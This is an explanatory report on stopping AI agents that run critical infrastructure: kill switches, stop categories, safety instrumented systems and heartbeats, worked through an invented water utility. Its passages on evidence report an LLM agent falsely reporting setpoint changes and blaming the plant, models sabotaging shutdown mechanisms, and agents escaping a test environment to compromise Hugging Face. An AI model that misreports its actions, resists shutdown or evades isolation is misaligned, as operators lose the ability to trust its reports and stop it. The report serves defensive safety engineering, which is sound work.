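# Kill switches, behavioural baselines and cascade containment for AI agents in critical infrastructure

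## How physical processes are controlled and where AI agents come in

Waterworks, power grids, gas plants and railways run mostly on automatic control. Small computers continuously compare instrument readings with target values and operate pumps, valves and breakers, while people in a control room watch and occasionally step in. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from the office IT that handles email and invoices. In the past decade, AI agents have begun to do some of this work. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools or control interfaces, without approval of each step.

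Mistakes in operational technology (OT) have physical effects, and the physical process determines how long anyone has to correct them. Plants that use agents therefore need a kill switch, which is any way to end an agent's ability to act, whatever it is doing and without its cooperation. They also need a behavioural baseline, a record of normal behaviour to compare with later behaviour, and barriers against cascades, in which one failure causes others. What each of these can do depends on the machinery the plant had before it added the agent.

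### The control loop

For example, a town might get its water by gravity from a tank on a hill. A sensor measures the depth of the water in the tank. A controller, often a programmable logic controller (PLC), compares the sensor's reading with the setpoint (the target value) and sends a command to an actuator, here the pump that lifts water into the tank. The pump changes the level, the sensor registers the change, and the controller repeats the same fixed cycle.

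The standard rule inside such a controller is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID, which Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese maker of control systems, traces to a proposal by Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. If e is the gap between the setpoint and the measured value, the controller's output u is

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

The first term responds to the current gap, the second to the gap accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. Engineers tune the three constants to the process. With a setpoint of 3.6 m and a level of 3.4 m, e is 0.2 m and the pump's output rises. As the tank fills, the first term shrinks and the output falls.

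PID control works poorly when several disturbances occur at once, such as changes in both weather and raw material, or when targets keep moving. Many plants therefore add a second program, advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sends new setpoints to the PID loops. Where APC also fails, experienced operators set the valves by hand.

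One program may therefore choose the setpoint while a lower-level one holds the process to it. The lower-level program will do this whether or not the setpoint is sensible, so other safeguards are needed. Controllers can reject values outside fixed limits. Interlocks block an action, such as starting a pump, unless certain conditions are met. Hazardous plants add a safety instrumented system (SIS), with separate sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring the process to its safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm.

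### From field devices to the business network

The Purdue model, the usual map of this equipment, sorts a company's devices and networks into levels by their distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses the model to describe where AI fits. The table condenses that document's version of the model.

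| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of training data; spotting large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing, keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room systems and operator screens for one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
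| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems; historians, which store past process data | Predicting maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office IT, business planning | Language models and AI agents for workflows; analysis of OT and IT data together |

According to the agencies, predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the plant has exported. The agencies describe this common practice in a table of "established and potential" uses. The table does not count actual deployments or prohibit other arrangements, and everything in the document is voluntary.

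Its scope is also narrower than its definition of AI. The definition is broad enough to include ladder logic, the rung-by-rung programs that PLCs have run for decades, and even some safety instrumented systems. The advice concentrates on machine learning, LLMs and agents because the agencies think these raise harder safety and security questions. They say LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They also urge caution with any AI that directly influences control, because problems can grow before an operator notices them.

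### Three degrees of authority

The effect of an agent's output on the plant is a better guide to how much the agent can do than its place in the Purdue model. Cloud software can move a valve if somebody has built the connection, while a model inside a PLC may only raise alarms.

When an agent only makes recommendations, nothing happens until a person acts. It might propose filling the tank before the morning peak, and an operator decides whether to do it. Such a system doesn't strictly meet the definition of an agent given above, though vendors freely call it one.

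An agent that changes setpoints acts on the plant through the existing programmable logic controller (PLC). If the agent raises a setpoint from 3.6 m to 3.8 m, the PLC runs the pump to reach the new target, within whatever limits its engineers programmed. The agent can choose a bad target, but it can't control how the pump reaches it.

The most far-reaching authority an agent can have is to drive the actuators or rewrite the control logic. An agent that drives actuators takes over the PLC's job and decides the valve opening or pump speed itself. One that rewrites logic changes the program the controller runs from then on, even when the agent is switched off. Research on using language models to produce control code is well under way. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, cites two such projects, Agents4PLC and Spec2Control. Producing code is a much smaller step than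 loading it into a running plant unsupervised.

In 2022, Yokogawa described nearly the same levels, in which AI suggests setpoints to people, enters them itself, or sets the valves. It did not include a level where AI rewrites the control logic. Two early projects show why plants give AI more control.

### Two early cases

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool Google's data centres with less electricity. The data centres' operators decided which recommendations to carry out, and their approval served as the safeguard. The recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 per cent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But carrying them out took the operators too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*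 (Gamble and Gao, 2018) recounts that they asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work, which meant giving the system more authority.

In the system that followed, a cloud-based AI took a snapshot of thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the AI picked those that would use the least energy within its safety constraints. It sent them to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out. This double check was one of eight safeguards. The AI also discarded actions for which its confidence estimate was low. Software monitored the constraints continuously and, if one was violated, moved the cooling smoothly to a neutral state. The cloud and the building stayed in constant communication, and ordinary rules served as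 a backup. Operators could override the AI or leave AI mode at any time.

Gamble and Gao report that the improvement grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent after nine months. They had deliberately restricted the AI to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. The company made the comparison itself, against the centres' own past performance. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured and saw uses in other industries, but their figures end in July 2018, too early to judge long-term reliability.

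Yokogawa's AI ran a distillation column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, at a chemical plant in Japan then owned by JSR. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. Rain or snow could disturb the process, and neither PID nor APC had ever controlled the column's two key valves, so operators set them by hand. The AI was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through scored trial and error.

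The AI learned by trial and error in a simulator that Yokogawa built from the plant's design data. Engineers then checked the resulting model against live data and past records, including how it would have handled past problems, and veteran operators judged its instructions. For a time, the operators entered the AI's valve settings into the control system by hand before the AI controlled the valves directly. The existing interlocks stayed in force, emergency shutdown and fire protection stayed connected, and the two companies had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. Yokogawa says the product met its specification throughout and that people had little to do beyond monitoring.

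In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that the operators rang him several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. An improved model took over in April 2022. After it had run the column for almost a year, the plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system (Yokogawa, 2023). Its use is now routine. The plant says steam use is down by 40 per cent, and the current model works within 5 per cent of the target level.

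When asked about their worries, the plant's staff said they could simply stop the AI and return to normal operation. But for these two valves, normal operation used to mean a skilled person operating them. The longer the AI runs the column, the less practice that person gets, and CISA and its partners list this loss of manual skill among the risks of AI in OT.

### What is running by late 2026

Reinforcement learning has gone furthest. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated agents were directly controlling the removal of acid gases at Saudi Aramco's large Fadhili gas plant. The three-phase rollout followed the Japanese pattern of training the agents in a simulator and then integrating them with the plant's existing control system and its safety functions. In initial results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and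 about 5 per cent less power. These are the vendor's figures, published while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

Products that use language models mostly advise operators. Honeywell's control-room assistant uses them to analyse plant data, and in pilots at companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies it predicted alarms five to ten minutes ahead, according to Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant*. In July 2026, Emerson introduced five agents for power and water plants, due that autumn, which sort alarms, trace faults and look for wear (Emerson, 2026). They act only with human approval. Emerson plans 28 more and mentions early deployments at utilities that it doesn't name. The announcement doesn't specify how far the five agents rely on language models. The water utility system described in *VODA.ai Introduces Advisor, a Conversational and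 Agentic Decision Support AI* (2026) is used on the business side, for planning work such as pipe replacement, and doesn't control pumps.

POWER Magazine's *No Boots on Deck?* gives one reason for this restraint: a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, which is harmless in a draft report but hazardous in a process plant. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) adds that the models hallucinate, producing plausible but false output, and have no built-in understanding of physics. Researchers tend to respond by restricting what the model can do on its own. For fault recovery, which still relies heavily on operators, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) lets the LLM propose actions and has a separate validator check each one before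 it is carried out.

*Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports an experiment on live equipment in which LLM agents changed setpoints in an industrial plant. Every change went through a safety layer, and no person sent commands to the plant. Over 14 runs, the layer received 61 commands and refused 25. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint that was off limits for the run, nine would have exceeded the limit on cumulative change, and one was too large a step. The agents still brought the temperature or other controlled variable into its target band in 12 of the 14 runs.

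The agents' reports were more troubling. With GLM-5.2, 24 to 68 per cent of the factual claims in a run had no support in the evidence from that turn, compared with 4 to 19 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data every turn. In one run, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes, giving confirming values for four of them. Twice, when the real setpoint turned out not to have moved, the agent attributed the discrepancy to the plant. The safety layer could refuse a bad command, but it did not protect anyone relying on the agent's account of its actions.

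Fourteen runs on one plant is a small sample, and the rest of the public evidence is also limited. Nearly all the performance figures come from vendors or their customers. Gadget's *Water management needs AI* cites a Xylem estimate that around 15 per cent of large water utilities use AI, but Xylem sells water technology, and the figure covers AI of any kind without showing what authority it has. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, but this doesn't show that grids already run on them. None of the product announcements above describes a language model changing setpoints in a working utility without a person's approval. That is weak evidence that it never happens, because utilities have little reason to advertise it. CISA and its partners also note that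 some OT devices now come with AI built in, so an operator could acquire it through a routine purchase.

### A water utility with three agents

The worked examples from here on use an invented water utility that is somewhat ahead of documented practice and has three agents. The pump-scheduling agent decides when to pump water up to the tank and sends commands to the pumps. The chlorine-dosing agent changes the setpoint of the dosing controller. The electricity-purchase agent runs on the business network and buys power for the hours when pumping will be cheapest, so its purchases affect the pump schedule.

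Chlorine control is the slowest of the three problems. Too little chlorine lets harmful microorganisms survive, too much creates by-products linked to disease, and the concentration at any tap depends on decisions made earlier and elsewhere in the network. Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026) trained AI controllers for this task entirely in simulation, because researchers can't test dosing strategies on a town's drinking water.

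The tank can overflow within minutes. It has an area of 100 square metres, the water stands at 3.6 m, and it overflows at 4.0 m, which leaves room for 0.4 m × 100 m² = 40 cubic metres. If the pump-scheduling agent sends a faulty order that adds a net 8 cubic metres a minute, the level rises 8 cm a minute and the tank overflows after 40 ÷ 8 = 5 minutes. A monitor that took one snapshot every five minutes, as Google's system did in 2018, might record a normal level in one snapshot and an overflow in the next.

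A person or an automatic system has to notice that the order is wrong and stop the pumping within those five minutes. If stopping takes two minutes, the bad order has to be noticed within the first three. A rising tank level is little evidence of a bad order by itself, because tanks are meant to fill. Telling a bad order from an ordinary one needs a record of what this agent normally does at this hour.

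Meanwhile, the dosing agent raises the chlorine because more water is moving, and the purchasing agent buys more electricity because the pumps are drawing more power. Containing the fault means keeping these reactions from becoming failures themselves, so the utility has to know which agent went wrong first. Even stopping the right agent can cause new problems. If the utility shuts off the pump-scheduling agent and leaves the pumps idle, the tank that was about to overflow starts to drain before the evening peak, and the utility has already bought the night's electricity for the cancelled pumping schedule.

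## What it means to stop an agent that controls a physical process

Suppose an operator at the water utility notices the faulty pumping order after two minutes and shuts down the pump-scheduling agent's software. The tank still overflows, because the pump controller already has the ordered flow as its setpoint and acts on it in every cycle, whether or not the agent is running. At shutdown, the water stands at 3.76 m and the tank has room for another 24 cubic metres. At a net inflow of 8 cubic metres a minute, it fills in three more minutes.

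The operator could switch off the pumps instead. If the town is drawing 4 cubic metres a minute, the pumps must have been delivering 12, and without them the level falls by 4 cm a minute. The 376 cubic metres in the tank would last 94 minutes at that rate, and less once the evening peak begins. A setpoint of 4 cubic metres a minute would hold the level steady, but it differs from both the agent's last order and zero, so a person or another program has to work it out.

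"Stopping the agent" can mean shutting down the agent itself, which prevents new commands, stopping its effects by cancelling or replacing commands the machinery is still carrying out, or stopping the process by bringing the equipment to rest. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, if an operator switches off the pumps but leaves the agent running, the agent may turn them back on.

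Engineers can make an agent's commands lapse when it stops by programming the controller to drop any command the agent doesn't keep renewing. They then have to choose what the controller does instead, which again requires them to work out the right flow. Google's cooling system used a neutral state for this purpose.

An agent can have effects that no controller governs. An opinion piece in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so staff have to find out whether it is still pending. The same problem arises when the utility's purchasing agent has already bought electricity.

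### Safe states, fail-safe and fail-operational

A safe state must be one the process can stay in. Turning off the tank's pumps doesn't qualify, because the town starts to run out of water after about an hour. Chlorine dosing is harder to stop safely, since turning it off rules out an overdose but sends untreated water towards the taps. Holding the last setpoint is usually better, provided the incoming water stays much the same and the setpoint wasn't itself the mistake.

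Equipment is fail-safe if its own failure takes the process towards a safe state. For example, a spring can close a valve when the power fails. Safety instrumented systems are also commonly designed so that losing power or a signal starts the shutdown. The legal scholar Oren Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that this is the dominant industry practice, but the relevant standard does not require it.

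The same principle can apply to communication. Perez found an example in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. Guards protected a stalled train by clipping small explosive charges to the rail behind it, and a driver who set one off had to stop. If no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

Fail-operational equipment keeps doing its job after a fault, at least until the process reaches a point where it can stop. This usually takes spare sensors, computers and power supplies, so it costs more. Plants need it where they can't reach a safe state quickly. If an agent runs the plant, someone or something else must also be able to do the agent's work. On the Japanese distillation column, that was a skilled operator.

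### The three stop categories for machines

Machine builders have had a vocabulary for stopping for decades. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** removes power from the actuators immediately. The machine coasts, or a mechanical brake halts it.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop under power and then removes the power.
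- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

For the utility's pumps, a category 0 stop means opening the electrical contacts. This is the quickest option, but the water in the pipe up to the tank has momentum, and stopping it suddenly can send a damaging pressure surge through the pipe. A category 1 stop might slow the pumps evenly over 30 seconds before cutting the power. The tank rises by little more than a centimetre in that time, so with 24 cm left the utility can use the gentler stop.

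Category 2 suits a machine that has to hold a position or restart quickly. But a pump at rest with its power on can still respond to the next command, including one from the agent that caused the problem, so a category 2 stop works as part of a kill switch only if something also blocks the agent's commands. Under the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

All three categories concern only the machine, so someone else has to determine whether the tank and the town are safe once the pumps have stopped.

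### When off is not safe

A level conveyor belt comes close to the ideal case, because it stops when it loses power and little happens afterwards. A sloping belt can run backwards under its load unless a brake holds it. An escalator needs more care still because it carries people. According to Perez, operators normally halt an escalator with a "glide stop" that slows the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 m), whereas the emergency button acts at once and can throw riders off their feet.

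A nuclear reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. Inserting the control rods ends the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay in the fuel continues to produce heat, at first several per cent of the reactor's full output. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted. An agent that set such a reactor's output could be fail-safe, but one that ran the cooling would need a fail-operational arrangement.

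Generation and consumption on a power grid have to match at every moment. A mismatch changes the grid's frequency, and if the frequency strays too far, protection systems start disconnecting generators and customers. If an agent that schedules power stations is stopped, the stations can hold their last setpoints, but demand soon changes, so another controller has to take over the balancing before the mismatch grows too large. Disconnecting the stations would be worse, because the grid would lose their supply as well.

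An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes. The order took effect immediately, but Perez recounts that it let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". Road vehicles can reach a safe state more easily, although driverless cars that each stop safely can together block a city.

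The worst of his cases is the runaway train at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. With the engine off, the air pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

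The firefighters had good reason to switch off the burning engine, but doing so was fatal because the engine was also holding the train still. An agent can similarly take on functions that nobody listed. After a year in service, the pump-scheduling agent may also be turning over the tank's water often enough to keep the chlorine effective, though nobody asked it to. The utility needs to find out what the agent actually does before deciding that it is safe to switch off.

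### Where an agent can be cut off

An agent is made of connected parts, and each connection can be cut. The AI model produces text or data, often on a provider's servers. A program at the utility calls the model and carries out its output. Perez stresses this division because a model's refusal to shut down has no effect unless the program acts on it. The program is conventional software, so conventional measures such as closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it.

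The table follows the chain from the model to the pump. A command gateway is a component that all of an agent's commands to the plant must pass through, and that can refuse them.

| Where to cut | What it halts | What it leaves running | What else it disables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | New decisions from the model | The agent's program, with any queued commands; the last setpoint | Every other agent or tool that uses the service |
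| Running process and sub-agents | The agent's program and any helpers that staff find and end | Helpers on other machines; jobs already scheduled; the last setpoint | The agent's monitoring and any useful work it was doing |
| Credentials (passwords and digital keys) | New logins and requests under that identity | The program; possibly sessions that are already open; the last setpoint | Anything that shares the credential |
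| Network path | Traffic across the cut | The equipment on both sides; the last setpoint | Remote monitoring, alarms and operator access on the same path |
| Command gateway | The agent's commands to the plant | The agent, which can still read data; the last setpoint | Other users of the gateway, if the block isn't selective |
| Actuator power | The physical movement | The agent and the controller, both still issuing commands | Any other way of running that equipment, including the fallback controller |

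Only cutting power to the actuators acts directly on the pumps, and it leaves no one able to run them. The other cuts leave the bad setpoint in place, so the utility needs to cut off the agent and then correct the setpoint. If the operator corrects the setpoint first, the agent can overwrite it a second later.

The gateway is the best place to block the pump-scheduling agent. A block there ends the agent's influence on the pumps but leaves the operator's screens and the fallback controller working. The agent can keep running, which helps investigators find out what went wrong. However, the block works only if the agent has no other route to the controller, such as a maintenance connection that someone forgot to remove.

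Cuts further up the chain are less certain. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". This is partly deliberate, because software engineers regard any single point of failure as a serious defect and even plan for someone pulling the power supply on some of the machines, according to *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. That makes it hard to shut down a model everywhere. A utility only needs to keep one agent off its pumps, and to do that it must control its own connections, not the provider's data centre.

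Operators can easily miss sub-agents, the helpers that some agents start to handle parts of a job. Ending the parent program doesn't necessarily end them, and they may hold their own credentials. A provider's control over its own service also doesn't automatically extend to independently operated copies, as Gulf News notes, so the provider may be unable to stop a model that the utility runs on its own hardware.

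The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. It said organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents immediately. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that, besides stopping the AI process, organisations may need controls that rapidly restrict network access and interrupt communications between the agents and the infrastructure running their models.

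Other parts of the advice make such cuts more precise. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, so that revoking one agent's credentials doesn't disable other agents. It also recommends separating where an agent runs from the service that runs its model, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports. An organisation can then cut the link between the two without shutting down either.

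The advice is provisional, and formal guidance will replace it. It covers cyber risk and is meant for any organisation that builds environments for highly autonomous agents. For many office tasks, halting the agent's activity is most of what a shutdown requires. A utility that followed the advice exactly could cut the pump-scheduling agent off from its model within seconds and still flood the ground around the tank if the pumps kept running.

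### Perez's four paradigms and six failures

Perez treats stopping a technology as an institutional problem as well as an engineering one. He asks what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. He uses the answers to define four paradigms, each with a typical case.

Stopping an escalator is the simple case because the danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is generally safe. People can still fail to press it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

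A process plant must be shut down in sequence, because it may control heat, pressure and reacting chemicals only while it runs, and an abrupt halt can release them. Trained operators and automatic systems carry out the sequence using thresholds that engineers have set in advance.

Stopping a train has to be coordinated across the network, because halting one train changes what is safe for the others. Knowledge and authority are divided among passengers, drivers, signallers and controllers. On current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, which worked as designed, but nobody told them so. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

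In the fourth paradigm, agentic AI, the action is spread across models, tools, cloud services and several companies. Each company can stop only part of the system. The system may also bypass a stop and corrupt the evidence for stopping it.

Perez uses six scenarios, some hypothetical and some drawn from real events, to show how stops fail. The right-hand column below applies each one to the water utility.

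| Perez's scenario | Why the stop fails | A counterpart at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations | Speed and finality: reversing the sales is slow, costly and incomplete | The purchasing agent buys a week of electricity in seconds |
| An agent overheats a connected oven while only a child is present | Access: the person on the spot has no permission and no mechanical stop | A contractor sees the tank overflowing but has no login and finds no button |
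| An agent diverts power to its own computation and takes down a country's desalination plants | Aftermath: halting the agent doesn't restore the plants, which need days | The tank has run dry, and stopping the agent doesn't refill it |
| A system gets round the safeguards on a powerful model and uses it to cause a catastrophe | Evidence and resistance: proof may grow scarcer as the stakes rise, and the system may fight the stop | The dosing agent alters the chlorine readings that operators use to judge it |
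| An assistant drifts beyond its task, one reasonable step at a time | Aggregation: no single step justifies a stop | The dosing agent raises the chlorine slightly every day |
| A pilot continues an unstable landing approach | Decision: the stop is available and mandatory, and the pilot doesn't use it | An operator sees the alarm and waits for the level to settle |

The pilot's case has the best figures. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project which found that only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in the required go-around, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and tries again. Those pilots had the training, authority and controls to go around. Anyone designing a kill switch that depends on a person's decision within three minutes has to allow for the possibility that the person won't act.

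### A new kind of problem, or a harder railway?

Perez calls the railway a bridge to agentic AI but holds that AI changes the problem "in kind", because a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to stop it and act to defeat that mechanism. A train resists stopping only through its momentum, and even Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated in emissions tests because people had programmed them to.

Much of his fourth paradigm nonetheless describes a problem that railways also faced, but with more owners involved. A signaller would recognise both divided control and a halt in one place that leaves activity running in another. Railways dealt with these through common rule books and signals that meant the same to everyone. AI has nothing comparable, but institutions could in principle supply it. Only one of the six scenarios, the catastrophe, depends on an agent's resistance, and the unstable approach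 could happen without AI.

There is substantial evidence that models resist shutdown, but it is hard to apply to a plant. Perez cites Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 per cent of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that take priority over a user's message, made most models more likely to resist. Another benchmark, built from realistic and harmless situations, found a shutdown resistance rate of about 16 per cent, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour it covered. Perez acknowledges that the test dilemmas are stylised, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how common such behaviour is in real use.

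He also points to July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This incident carries more weight because it happened outside any staged shutdown experiment. But in his account the agents were evading their isolation and the program that scored them, not an order to stop. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it from its own side without knowing its source.

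Plant engineers have had to think about software that attacks the stop mechanism for some time. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found Triton, malware built to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Triton came from outside, and a plant can try to keep such malware out, but an agent is already inside with valid credentials, and staff may depend on its reports. Those reports can mislead staff even when the agent isn't trying to deceive them, as the false reports of setpoint changes in the live-plant experiment showed.

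Whether an agent belongs to Perez's fourth paradigm depends mainly on what its program is permitted to do. If the pump-scheduling agent can only send flow setpoints through a gateway it can't alter, stopping it is like a process-plant shutdown with some railway coordination, whatever the model produces. If the agent can also run code on the gateway's server, start helpers elsewhere or obtain new credentials, it could get around a stop, and Perez's claim holds. A utility can largely choose which of these agents it installs, but it can't assume that the gateway is out of the agent's reach. Turner reports that the NCSC warns that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in the technical controls around them, and that it encourages organisations to use several layers of isolation and check their configurations regularly.

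## How a stop mechanism is made reliable

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing by pipeline into Tank 912 at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. At 3.05 the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck. The control-room screen kept showing the same level as the tank filled, and three high-level alarms didn't sound because they all relied on that gauge. A separate switch that should have closed the pipeline valves automatically didn't work either. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5.37, and the vapour exploded just after six. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people, and the site burned for five days.

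*Buncefield*, published by Britain's major-hazard regulators (the Competent Authority) after the criminal trial, shows that the tank had much less protection than it appeared to have. All three alarms relied on one gauge, which had already stuck 14 times since the end of August. The separate switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off. The operators' screen also had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever fitted the function behind it, and some of the supervisors didn't know that.

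The water utility's kill switch could fail in each of these ways, even though Buncefield had no AI agents. Its stop path is the whole chain from detecting a danger to the physical effect. That path may go unused for years and then have to work within minutes.

### What the stop path must not share with the agent

If the program that stops the pump-scheduling agent runs on the agent's own server, one crash or power failure can disable both. Separate hardware avoids this, provided the stop program has its own sensor and valve as well as its own computer. Separate software guards against a bug or bad update that affects both programs.

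The agent's credentials are easy to overlook. If its account can edit the command gateway's rules, the agent can remove its own restrictions, by accident or otherwise. At Buncefield, anyone in the control room could change any setting in the gauging system, including the alarm levels, though the regulators found no sign that this contributed to the accident. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide written with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends running agents where they can't write to the logs and prohibiting them from changing their own privileges.

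Judgement is the hardest thing to separate. Suppose the utility adds a second agent to supervise the first, and both use the same model and read the same tank gauge. If the gauge sticks at 3.6 m, both will conclude that nothing is wrong. The guide suggests having a secondary agent check new tasks against policy before execution. That can catch many errors, but it is much less useful if the two agents tend to make the same ones. A float that rises with the water detects only the water level, but that is what matters for preventing an overflow.

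The guide also warns that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid shutdown. A plant therefore needs a stop that works without the agent's cooperation, and a way to confirm that the agent has stopped without relying on its own report. The guide recommends configuring agents to halt and call a person when a situation is uncertain, but this depends on the agent, so it can only be an extra safeguard. The agencies advise using agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude running a town's pumps.

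### The safety instrumented system

Long before AI agents arrived, process plants dealt with the problem of shared equipment by using safety instrumented systems (SIS), which have their own sensors, logic and actuators. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries.

Under these standards, engineers start from a hazard and work out how much rarer it has to become. Suppose the utility expects one pumping order every five years that would overflow the tank, and will accept one overflow every thousand years. The safety system may then fail on only one in 200 of those orders, a probability of 0.005. For systems that rarely have to act, the standards sort these targets into safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 covers average failure probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, SIL 2 from 0.01 down to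 0.001, and so on to SIL 4, so the tank's safety system needs SIL 2.

The safety system could consist of a float switch at 3.85 m, a small safety controller, a valve on the inlet pipe and a contactor (a heavy-duty switch that cuts the pumps' power). None of the wiring passes through the command gateway or the ordinary pump controller. When the float rises, the valve closes and the pumps stop, and both stay that way until a person resets the system. Until then, the agent's orders for 12 cubic metres a minute have no effect.

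The utility still needs a kill switch, because the safety system reacts only to high water and leaves the agent running. The command gateway can block every kind of command the agent sends, but it usually runs as ordinary control software. Under IEC 61511, a protective layer in the ordinary control system can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, however good the software is. The tank needs a 200-fold reduction, so the gateway isn't enough by itself.

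These two standards cover functional safety, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists poor understanding of it among the causes of the Buncefield accident. The company that installed and maintained the separate switch had not realised that the switch's design made it unsuitable as an independent safeguard against overfilling. The investigation board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for independent, automatic overflow prevention.

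### Stopping when the signal is lost

A fail-safe circuit lets a process run only while it receives a signal, so a cut wire, a blown fuse or a failed controller stops the process, for example by closing a tank's inlet valve.

A watchdog timer applies the same idea to a computer. The timer counts down, and the program has to keep resetting it. If the program hangs, the count reaches zero and the watchdog restarts the computer or switches its outputs to a preset state. The equivalent over a network is a heartbeat, a short message that one device sends another at fixed intervals.

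Suppose the pump controller is meant to receive a heartbeat every second. If the heartbeats cease, it drops the agent's order and pumps 4 cubic metres a minute, which holds the level steady at current demand. If the network loses 1 per cent of messages at random, a controller that stopped the agent at every missing heartbeat would do so falsely about every 100 seconds. Waiting for five missing heartbeats in a row reduces that to about once every 300 years and delays the stop by only five seconds. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the improvement would be smaller.

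A watchdog detects when the agent's heartbeat stops, but not when the agent makes a bad decision. The agent could send a heartbeat every second along with an order that floods the tank. It is safer to have an independent monitor send the heartbeat, and only while the water level and the agent's orders are within limits. The pumps then go to the safe flow whether the monitor finds a problem, crashes or loses its connection. The agent must not hold the digital key that authenticates the heartbeat, or it could send the heartbeat itself.

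Credentials that expire work in a similar way, but more slowly. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends them so that "the agents don't operate in perpetuity". They are a good way to stop an agent that everyone has forgotten. They won't keep the tank from overflowing, because it overflows in five minutes and even a short-lived credential can last 15.

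### The 300-second budget

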